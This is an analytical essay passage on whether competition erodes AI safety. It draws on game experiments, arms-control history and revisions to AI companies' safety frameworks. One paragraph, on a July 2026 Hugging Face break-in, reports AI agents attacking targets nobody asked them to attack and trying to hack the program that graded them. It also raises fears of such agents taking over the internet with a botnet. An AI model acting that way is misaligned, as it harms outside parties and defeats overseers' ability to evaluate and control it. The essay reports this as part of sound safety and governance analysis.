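Experiments like these are best at showing what happens when one rule changes. Barrett and Dannenberg drew all their groups from the same student population and gave them nearly the same game, so the threshold is the most likely reason why some groups cooperated and others did not. This is strong evidence that uncertainty about the threshold can destroy cooperation, at least among students, but much weaker evidence that AI developers will fail to cooperate in 20 cases out of 20.

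The players were also very different from the people who run AI companies. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants had an average age of 28 and could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee. Of the 471 recruits, 340 finished, and 27 dropped out because they failed a test of the rules five times. Chief executives have months to decide, expert advice, and far more to gain or lose. They have also reached their positions by competing, which may make them more eager to win than the average student. But they know their main rivals and can talk to them, unlike the anonymous online pairs. Some of these differences could make executives race more than the players did and others could make them race less, and the experiments cannot show which matters most.

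A government differs even more from a student, because it consists of many people who disagree and have to answer to others. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski took a small step toward representing this by dividing groups of 18 players into six "countries" of three. In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, he defends such games, arguing that they capture the basic interaction between negotiators even though a real conference is much more complicated.

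That defence works better for climate change than for AI. Climate negotiators broadly agree that emissions cause harm and that cutting them costs money, so an experimenter knows roughly which game to set up. AI developers and governments disagree about how large the danger is and how much a lead is worth. An experimenter has to choose the payoffs before anyone plays, so we cannot learn from the results which game the real rivals think they are in. It would help to ask officials and AI company staff what payoffs they see and then have them play the resulting game. Some of them have already been willing to spend an afternoon playing *Intelligence Rising*.

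## Historical cases of restraint and failed restraint

Historical cases involve real rivals and real stakes, but we cannot rerun them with one rule changed. We can instead compare them on five points that the models and experiments suggest: how much a party could gain by cheating, whether others could see it cheat, how many parties mattered, whether there was a substitute for what they gave up, and whether a shock had frightened them beforehand.

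### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal and advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee thought that inspections alone could not stop countries from making bombs. It wanted a United Nations agency to control the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself, with plants spread among several countries so that no country would have a big advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

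President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. The committee had left out penalties because, according to OSTI, a US Department of Energy archive, it did not want to suggest that it mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he also wanted a simple majority to decide on violations, so that no country could protect itself with its Security Council veto. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end, and could keep making them for most of the time until then.

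Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to disclose its research and its uranium before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. Secrecy about the two was the only bargaining power the Soviet Union had, he argued.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Each plan therefore required the other side to take the bigger risk first. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from being adopted. The Soviet Union tested a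 bomb in August 1949. Together, the United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to share it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the United States where to bomb Soviet plants. Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which hardly mattered because countries would be free to respond to a violation as they liked, including by going to war.

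Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned international control from a radical idea into official American policy, but it also showed Stalin the power of a weapon he did not have.

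### Treaties over things that rivals could see

The difficulty with inspections did not end with Baruch. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that it helps the other side to attack. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. In each period, a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability *λ*. If it has not succeeded, the other state notices it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be what the two states together save by having a deal, and *G* what the cheat would gain by becoming armed, compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed. Leaving aside the cost of arming, a deal can last only if

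[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG*.

If *λ* is 10% and nobody can detect the effort, the deal fails once *G* exceeds *S*. If the other state has a 50% chance of noticing, the deal can survive until *G* is 5.5 times *S*. Inspectors raise the chance of detection, *τ*, but they may also discover the inspected state's weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman think Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War for this reason, since the United States was trying to help overthrow Saddam Hussein and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

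The best support for this theory comes from rivals that agreed to some limits but not others. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They could not agree to limit aircraft or armies. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and Britain feared that inspectors would find out how small its stocks of war material were. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, but they limited missiles in 1972, once they could count silos by satellite.

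Satellites could not keep track of smaller missiles on mobile launchers, so American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time for the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles. They then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves, and settled for less access and a sensor at a factory gate that could detect whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing anything else about it. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

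The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that seismic sensors can detect tests from a long distance. At the time, however, they could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside, and left underground tests legal.

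Two shocks helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed the public throughout the 1950s, and the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war ten months before they signed. But the treaty did more to protect public health than to restrain testing. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and nearly all of the later tests were underground. France and China refused to sign and later tested in the atmosphere.

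Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the others promised never to build any. Almost all the countries without nuclear weapons joined and kept their promise. Of the four that later built them, three had never joined and one had withdrawn. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an explanation by Boudreaux and colleagues for why the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed: the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve an American lead, but by 1968 each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

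In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly agreed to restrain other countries, and their own combined arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. The treaty's record also somewhat overstates its effect, because many members never wanted a bomb, and some, such as Japan and West Germany, had American protection instead. Inspectors also missed secret nuclear work. Iraq hid much of its programme until the Gulf War, and an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's in 2002.

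### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but includes no formal process for inspections (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other governments were suspicious but could not prove anything. The full scale of the programme came out only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

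The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but it cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention anyway. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. If his colleagues agreed, they were in something like a stag hunt, in which the United States was holding back but had no way to convince them.

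Germs are especially hard to monitor because they are microscopic and many have peaceful uses. Unlike the convention on biological weapons, the convention on chemical weapons has inspectors, who can visit any member state. Syria used chemical weapons after joining and failed to comply with the inspectors, so the other members suspended some of its rights. That penalty was mild, but the Soviet Union faced none while its biological weapons program remained secret.

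### Races against an absent rival

Poor information can also start a race without anyone breaking a promise. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap".

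By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped reduce the American estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, and the real number was probably about four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The program already had funding, contractors and supporters in Congress, and few politicians wanted to justify having fewer missiles. The Soviet Union was now behind, and it built hundreds of its own missiles.

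A government that cannot see its rival's progress can underestimate it as well as overestimate it. In the 1940s, the United States underestimated the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a joke from wartime Washington that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. This overconfidence made American officials less interested in international control, while their later overestimate of the Soviets made them build faster.

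Accurate information does not always stop a race. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but hardly anyone else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July.

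The United States continued its atomic bomb project when there was no longer a German programme to coordinate with, so this was not a coordination failure. It had found other reasons to finish, above all the war against Japan, and some officials also expected the bomb to strengthen the US position against the Soviet Union. AI developers who say they would slow down if their competitors did may mean it, as many of the physicists probably would have in 1942. But a project that starts because of a rival can continue after that reason is gone, especially when it is only months from completion.

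### Commercial rivals

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. In late 2010, Airbus announced a version of its A320 that would use much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, but that would have taken years longer, so it put bigger engines on the 737 instead. The engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It left the software out of the pilots' manual and assured airlines that their pilots would not need expensive simulator training. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

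Competition clearly made Boeing hurry the 737 MAX, but Airbus did not match Boeing's shortcuts, so this was not a race to the bottom. Rules existed, but Boeing did not fully explain the plane's flight-control software to the regulator, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. The two crashes cost the company over $20 billion, far more than the shortcuts saved. So a company can take a risk that is bad even for its own shareholders if the people in charge underestimate it. Regulators were able to ground the planes after the second crash, but it may be impossible to recall an AI after losing control of it.

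The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had a much better result, even though it also required commercial competitors to give something up. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two years earlier, British scientists had reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was well placed to sell replacements. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so countries had little to gain by refusing to join, and eventually all of them joined.

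CFCs also escape into the air, where anyone can measure them. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The monitoring was slow and could not identify individual factories, but it did not require China's permission.

### Scientists who held back

People have sometimes held back a technology without a treaty. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that people have slowed down or declined to pursue over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people tend to assume. But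 several of her examples involve a regulator restraining companies inside its own country, which is easier than two rivals restraining each other. She also concedes that some of the weapons on her list may just not be useful.

Her examples from genetics are more relevant to rivalry. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume the work with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and ruled out the most dangerous ones. American funders soon made the precautions a condition of their grants, then relaxed them over the next few years as the work proved safer than people had feared.

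A biologist who cheated could have gained a few months on a competitor, but would have had to publish the result to get credit for it. A company can keep an advance secret and still profit from it, but the biotechnology industry barely existed in 1975. Homeland Security Newswire similarly observes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, while commercial rivals rarely do.

Countries have also held back from human germline editing, which changes genes in ways that can be inherited. Grace notes that they did this without an explicit agreement, even though the technology might make them more competitive. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world, including many in China, condemned him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison,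 and China later made such work a crime.

The response may well have deterred others, but it came after the girls were born. He had hidden the work from the authorities, and the few foreign scientists he told did not stop him. Restraint also never meant giving up very much. Parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. A government that hoped for cleverer citizens would have to wait twenty years for them, whereas an AI developer might benefit within months of cheating.

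### A small and selected sample

People on both sides of the argument choose cases that support their view. Grace, who argued that slowing AI deserves more thought, lists technologies that people slowed. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws lessons for an AI treaty from the Baruch Plan and the missile talks. Someone who thought restraint was hopeless could list just as many broken promises. Hatz counts 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history, but they share a handful of episodes, so their agreement adds little evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome.

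The historical record is also incomplete. When people quietly decide not to build a technology, they leave few documents, so restraint looks rarer than it was. Countries that cheated without getting caught appear to have complied.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe reduce the risk of choosing only cases that fit their theory by examining all 24 types of technology that they think states have used to arm themselves in modern times. They ask how easily others can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is used in the armed forces and the economy. Wide use makes inspections more dangerous because inspectors will also see much that is unrelated to the agreement. Technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart fall into a "dead zone", which includes drones and cyber weapons. Rivals failed to reach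 agreements on almost all of these. Vaynman and Volpe judged each technology themselves while testing their own theory, so others might classify some differently.

Even a larger sample of weapons would include nothing like an AI that pursues its own aims. Germs can spread without help, but they cannot mislead an inspector or advise a government to ignore a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that additional nuclear weapons bring little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back, while AI has no obvious point at which further gains become small. If so, the gain from cheating on an AI agreement could keep growing. The historical cases are therefore better evidence of how human rivals treat each other than of how long people would have to correct a mistake with AI.

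### What separates success from failure

The table compares the cases on the five points, using rough judgements. For the missile gap and the Manhattan Project, "gain" means the gain from building more weapons, and "visible" refers to the rival's progress. For the 737 MAX, both terms refer to Boeing's shortcuts.

| Case | Gain from cheating | Visible to others | Main parties | Substitute | Shock first | Result |
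|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very large | No | 2 | No | Yes | No agreement |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | No | 2 | Nuclear weapons | No | Secret Soviet programme |
| Missile gap | Large | Not at first | 2 | Bombers | Yes | Race |
| Manhattan Project after 1944 | Large | Yes | 1 | Conventional war | Yes | Continued |
| 737 MAX | Moderate | No | 2 | A new design | No | Two crashes |
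| 1963 test ban | Small | Yes | 3 | Underground tests | Yes | Held, but narrow |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large for some | Partly | Many | Allies' protection | Partly | Mostly held |
| Montreal Protocol | Small | Yes | Few producers | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Asilomar | Small | Mostly | Many laboratories | Safer experiments | No | Held |
| Germline editing | Small so far | Not at once | Many | Embryo screening | No | One known breach |

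The number of parties explains little about whether restraint succeeds. Two countries could not agree on the Baruch Plan, while almost every country has kept to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A shock does not guarantee restraint and is not always needed for it. Baruch presented his plan less than a year after Hiroshima, and the biologists at Asilomar acted before anything had gone wrong. Political change at home may make agreement possible, as Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to New Books Network's summary. This would fit the 1987 missile treaty, which the Soviet Union signed under a new leader.

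The availability of substitutes explains the cases better, because every successful case of restraint had one. But substitutes work mainly by reducing the gain from cheating, and the Soviet Union made biological weapons even though it had nuclear ones. The size of the gain also explains the cases well, though it is hard to judge independently of the outcome. Historians may call a gain small partly because nobody tried very hard to get it.

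The cases where restraint held differ from the failures most clearly in whether others could detect cheating. This explains differences that the other four points do not, such as why the same governments, in the same years, limited battleships but not bombers, or banned nuclear tests in the air but not underground. Asilomar and germline editing suggest that people can hold back without much monitoring when they would gain little by cheating. When they stood to gain a lot, restraint lasted only where rivals could detect a serious breach from outside or admit inspectors without revealing much else.

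## What competition has done to companies' safety rules

Since 2023 frontier developers have published rules for their own conduct, known as safety frameworks. Most rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", in which the company promises to apply certain safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Companies can rewrite their own frameworks, and they have done so often enough to allow a rough check on premise 4. If competition weakens safety, the revisions are a good place to look for evidence.

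### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025), OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". OpenAI reasons that the rival's release would already have made the world more dangerous and limited how much OpenAI's own safeguards could help.

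Suppose safeguards ran from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90, and a rival released a similar system at 30. The last condition would let OpenAI drop to 31. OpenAI can't start a race to the bottom under this clause, but it could keep weakening its safeguards as rivals weaken theirs, as long as it stayed slightly above them. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concludes that the chief executive may deploy very dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do so.

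OpenAI's reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so one careless release makes everyone else's safeguards less useful. But a poorly controlled AI can still do harm even if another company already has one. The clause applies the same terms to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

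### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its new models. GPT-4 had been tested for six months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report cited eight people familiar with the matter. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

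But these figures measure calendar time, not how much testing OpenAI did. The company replied that it had automated many tests, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, so each one may have differed less from the last. If the same tests ran faster, safety did not suffer. But automation does not address two other complaints in the report. OpenAI had tried to bring out dangerous biological skills through training only in older, less capable models, and it sometimes tested unfinished versions of a model instead of the one it released, though it said the two were nearly identical.

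Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the safety report that normally accompanies a new model. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for major releases (Fortune, 2025). Anyone could use the model for free, but Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google then published a six-page card, followed by a longer report in late June. One governance expert found the card "meager", Fortune reported. Google denied breaking its commitments. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking its safety pledge. Google told TIME it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after the release, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*.

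The case suggests that a company in a hurry will neglect a voluntary promise when nobody can penalise it for doing so. But a late report does not prove that the tests were late or poor, and Google did not blame its rivals.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic blamed competition for dropping a safety pledge, which makes its case the most direct evidence for premise 4. In 2023 it said that its rules would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

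Anthropic described the reason as a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

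Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial did not settle whether they were dangerous. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company might be unable to put some safeguards in place alone, such as security that could stop the most capable state hackers. But a company without rivals could respond to that last problem by waiting, so competition matters even where the technical obstacle is real.

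Anthropic will still delay development if it has a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second situation, it will match their precautions. Neither situation covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in models of a single race. The requirement that every competitor be careful is also hard to meet. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting it, the chance that all five did would be only 33%. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

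In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a convincing pledge to slow down leads rivals to slow down too. But Anthropic was able to delete its own pledge less than two and a half years after making it.

The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals create similar risks anyway, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the policy director of METR, a research group that helped develop the original policy, who still worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually without triggering an alarm.

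### Counting the changes

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. OpenAI's 2025 revision weakened 30 commitments and strengthened 2, and Anthropic's version 3.0 weakened 56 and strengthened 4. In a typical example, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, replacing an example of doubling the pace of 2020–2024 with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

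The 75% figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened the frameworks falls to about 48%. Neither figure weights changes by importance, so dropping a pledge to pause counts the same as narrowing a reporting duty. Zhu first coded the documents with one of Anthropic's Claude models and used other Claude models to check the results, and no other person coded the documents independently. Zhu makes no claim about the companies' motives.

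Companies were less open about weakening their safety rules than about strengthening them. When a company published an account of its revision, readers could not have identified 70% of the weakenings from it, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For instance, OpenAI made its commitment to enable outside research and government access discretionary, but did not list this change among the twelve items in its change log. Rivals can still compare the old and new texts, but they will often miss a weakening if they rely on the summaries.

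### Whether rivals copy good practice

Anthropic also hoped to start a race to the top. It published its safety framework in September 2023, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. By December 2025, twelve companies had frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival does, but rivals' safety work also helped shape it. OpenAI acknowledges in the footnotes that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing risks. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. Google's missing model card caused a scandal only because publishing one had become normal.

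But government pressure may explain much of this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and most of the twelve published theirs only after that. European rules and California law now require large developers to have a framework.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described how AI companies might copy each other's responsible practices without government involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

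Amodei does not name the practices, count the candidates or say whether the other companies changed anything. He also runs Anthropic, which looks good in the story. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. Anthropic could test the claim by listing ten practices, asking candidates to mention five of them chosen at random, and checking a year later which ones its rivals had adopted.

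Independent scorecards give a rough test of whether good safety practices spread between companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would get 54%. If good practices spread easily, the typical company would be much closer to that figure. For example, Anthropic's first policy provided for an executive responsible for carrying it out, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. More than two years later, eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer.

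The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short document can score below a careless one with a long document. The grading involves judgement, and the criteria build on a proposal whose lead author also worked on the scorecard. A score also goes out of date as soon as a company revises its framework, as Anthropic did two months later. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do, with 33 indicators in six areas, but examines frameworks in less detail. A scorecard alone can't show whether competition caused a low score, but Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall together.

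### The cost of leading by example

Amodei admits that a race to the top works best when the safety-minded company is ahead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence to win a race to the top, and encouraging its rivals to join both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's own standards far too low. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example while in second place.

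Both effects can be real, and which matters more depends on their sizes. Suppose the world faces three dangerous years, with an 8% risk of disaster in each, before alignment research catches up. If a safety-minded leader got everyone to cut the yearly risk to 6%, but its progress made the dangerous period start a year earlier, that period would last four years. The total risk would be about 22% either way. Nobody knows the real numbers, or how fast AI would have developed if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI.

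Amodei also no longer wants to rely only on Anthropic's example. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he welcomed other companies' moves toward Anthropic's policy positions, but called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block dangerous models. By then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had made the risks to computer security hard to deny, so the other companies may have been responding to that evidence rather than to Anthropic's example.

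### Telling competition from other causes

Companies could loosen their safety rules for reasons unrelated to competition. The possible explanations lead to different predictions, but there is some evidence for each.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Companies loosen rules when rivals catch up or loosen theirs | Anthropic cites rivals, and OpenAI plans for careless ones |
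| Cost | Companies drop expensive rules even without close rivals | Anthropic kept safeguards it could afford and gave up promises it might not be able to keep |
| Changed beliefs about risk | Rules loosen where the danger looks smaller and tighten where it looks greater | Anthropic relaxed a threshold for self-copying AI in 2024 and strengthened biological safeguards in 2025 |
| Growth | More frequent releases leave less time for each one | OpenAI released models more often and automated tests |

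A company's stated reason for weakening its safety rules does not establish whether competition was the cause. A company that finds its rules too expensive can use competitors as an excuse, while one that is cutting corners to keep up may prefer to talk about flexibility. Anthropic's first big revision of its rules, in October 2024, weakened 47 commitments and strengthened 10, and the company described it as a more flexible and nuanced approach based on experience.

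The best evidence would come from an event that suddenly gave some developers closer rivals without changing their costs or what they knew about the risks. If those developers then cut more safety work than the others, competition would be the likely cause. But a rival's surprise release usually reveals new capabilities as well, and the leading developers all compete with each other, so they can't be compared with a group facing less competition. The timing of the revisions doesn't help much either. Among revisions that came with an account, 78% of changes weakened commitments before 2026 and 72% did afterwards. If competition was intensifying, the share should probably have risen, but this compares only three revisions with five.

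Weaker promises also don't necessarily mean weaker safeguards. In May 2025, between two revisions that loosened its rules overall, Anthropic activated its strongest protections up to that point against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It said it could do this alone at a reasonable cost. The record therefore supports a narrower claim than premise 4, that competition has made at least two leading developers less willing to promise safety unconditionally. It doesn't show that their systems have become less safe than they would have been without rivals.

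Anthropic's own table comes closest to testing premise 4, because it lists what the company will do alone next to what it thinks every developer should do. For models that could help a novice make known biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry even if it acts alone. For AI that can automate AI research, it thinks developers should be able to show that even users backed by powerful states could not cause a catastrophe with their models, but it won't guarantee that it will meet this standard itself. So at the highest level of capability, Anthropic has said in writing that it may accept less safety than it wants from every developer. Premise 4 also requires Anthropic's rivals to want the higher standard. Whether they do became a more practical question in July 2026, when developers began to pause some of their work.

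## The attempt by AI companies to slow down together in 2026

Between July and early December 2026, several frontier developers slowed parts of their work and asked the rest of the industry to do the same. This was collective restraint only if each company held back on the understanding that the others would too. A company that pauses because its own systems have just misbehaved may look the same from outside, but it decides when to pause and resume for its own reasons.

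### An attack by AI agents and a statement by staff

The first shock was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

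The other reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. METR later spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and found some support for this. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A sceptical newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, adds that METR's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Well-specified tasks are the easiest to automate, so the estimate may not apply to research that takes more judgement.

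Also in July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

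The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or promise one, so signing committed their employers to nothing. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Such knowledge would help rivals in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to. But the statement showed what many staff wanted, and their companies may act differently.

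### The pauses of August and September

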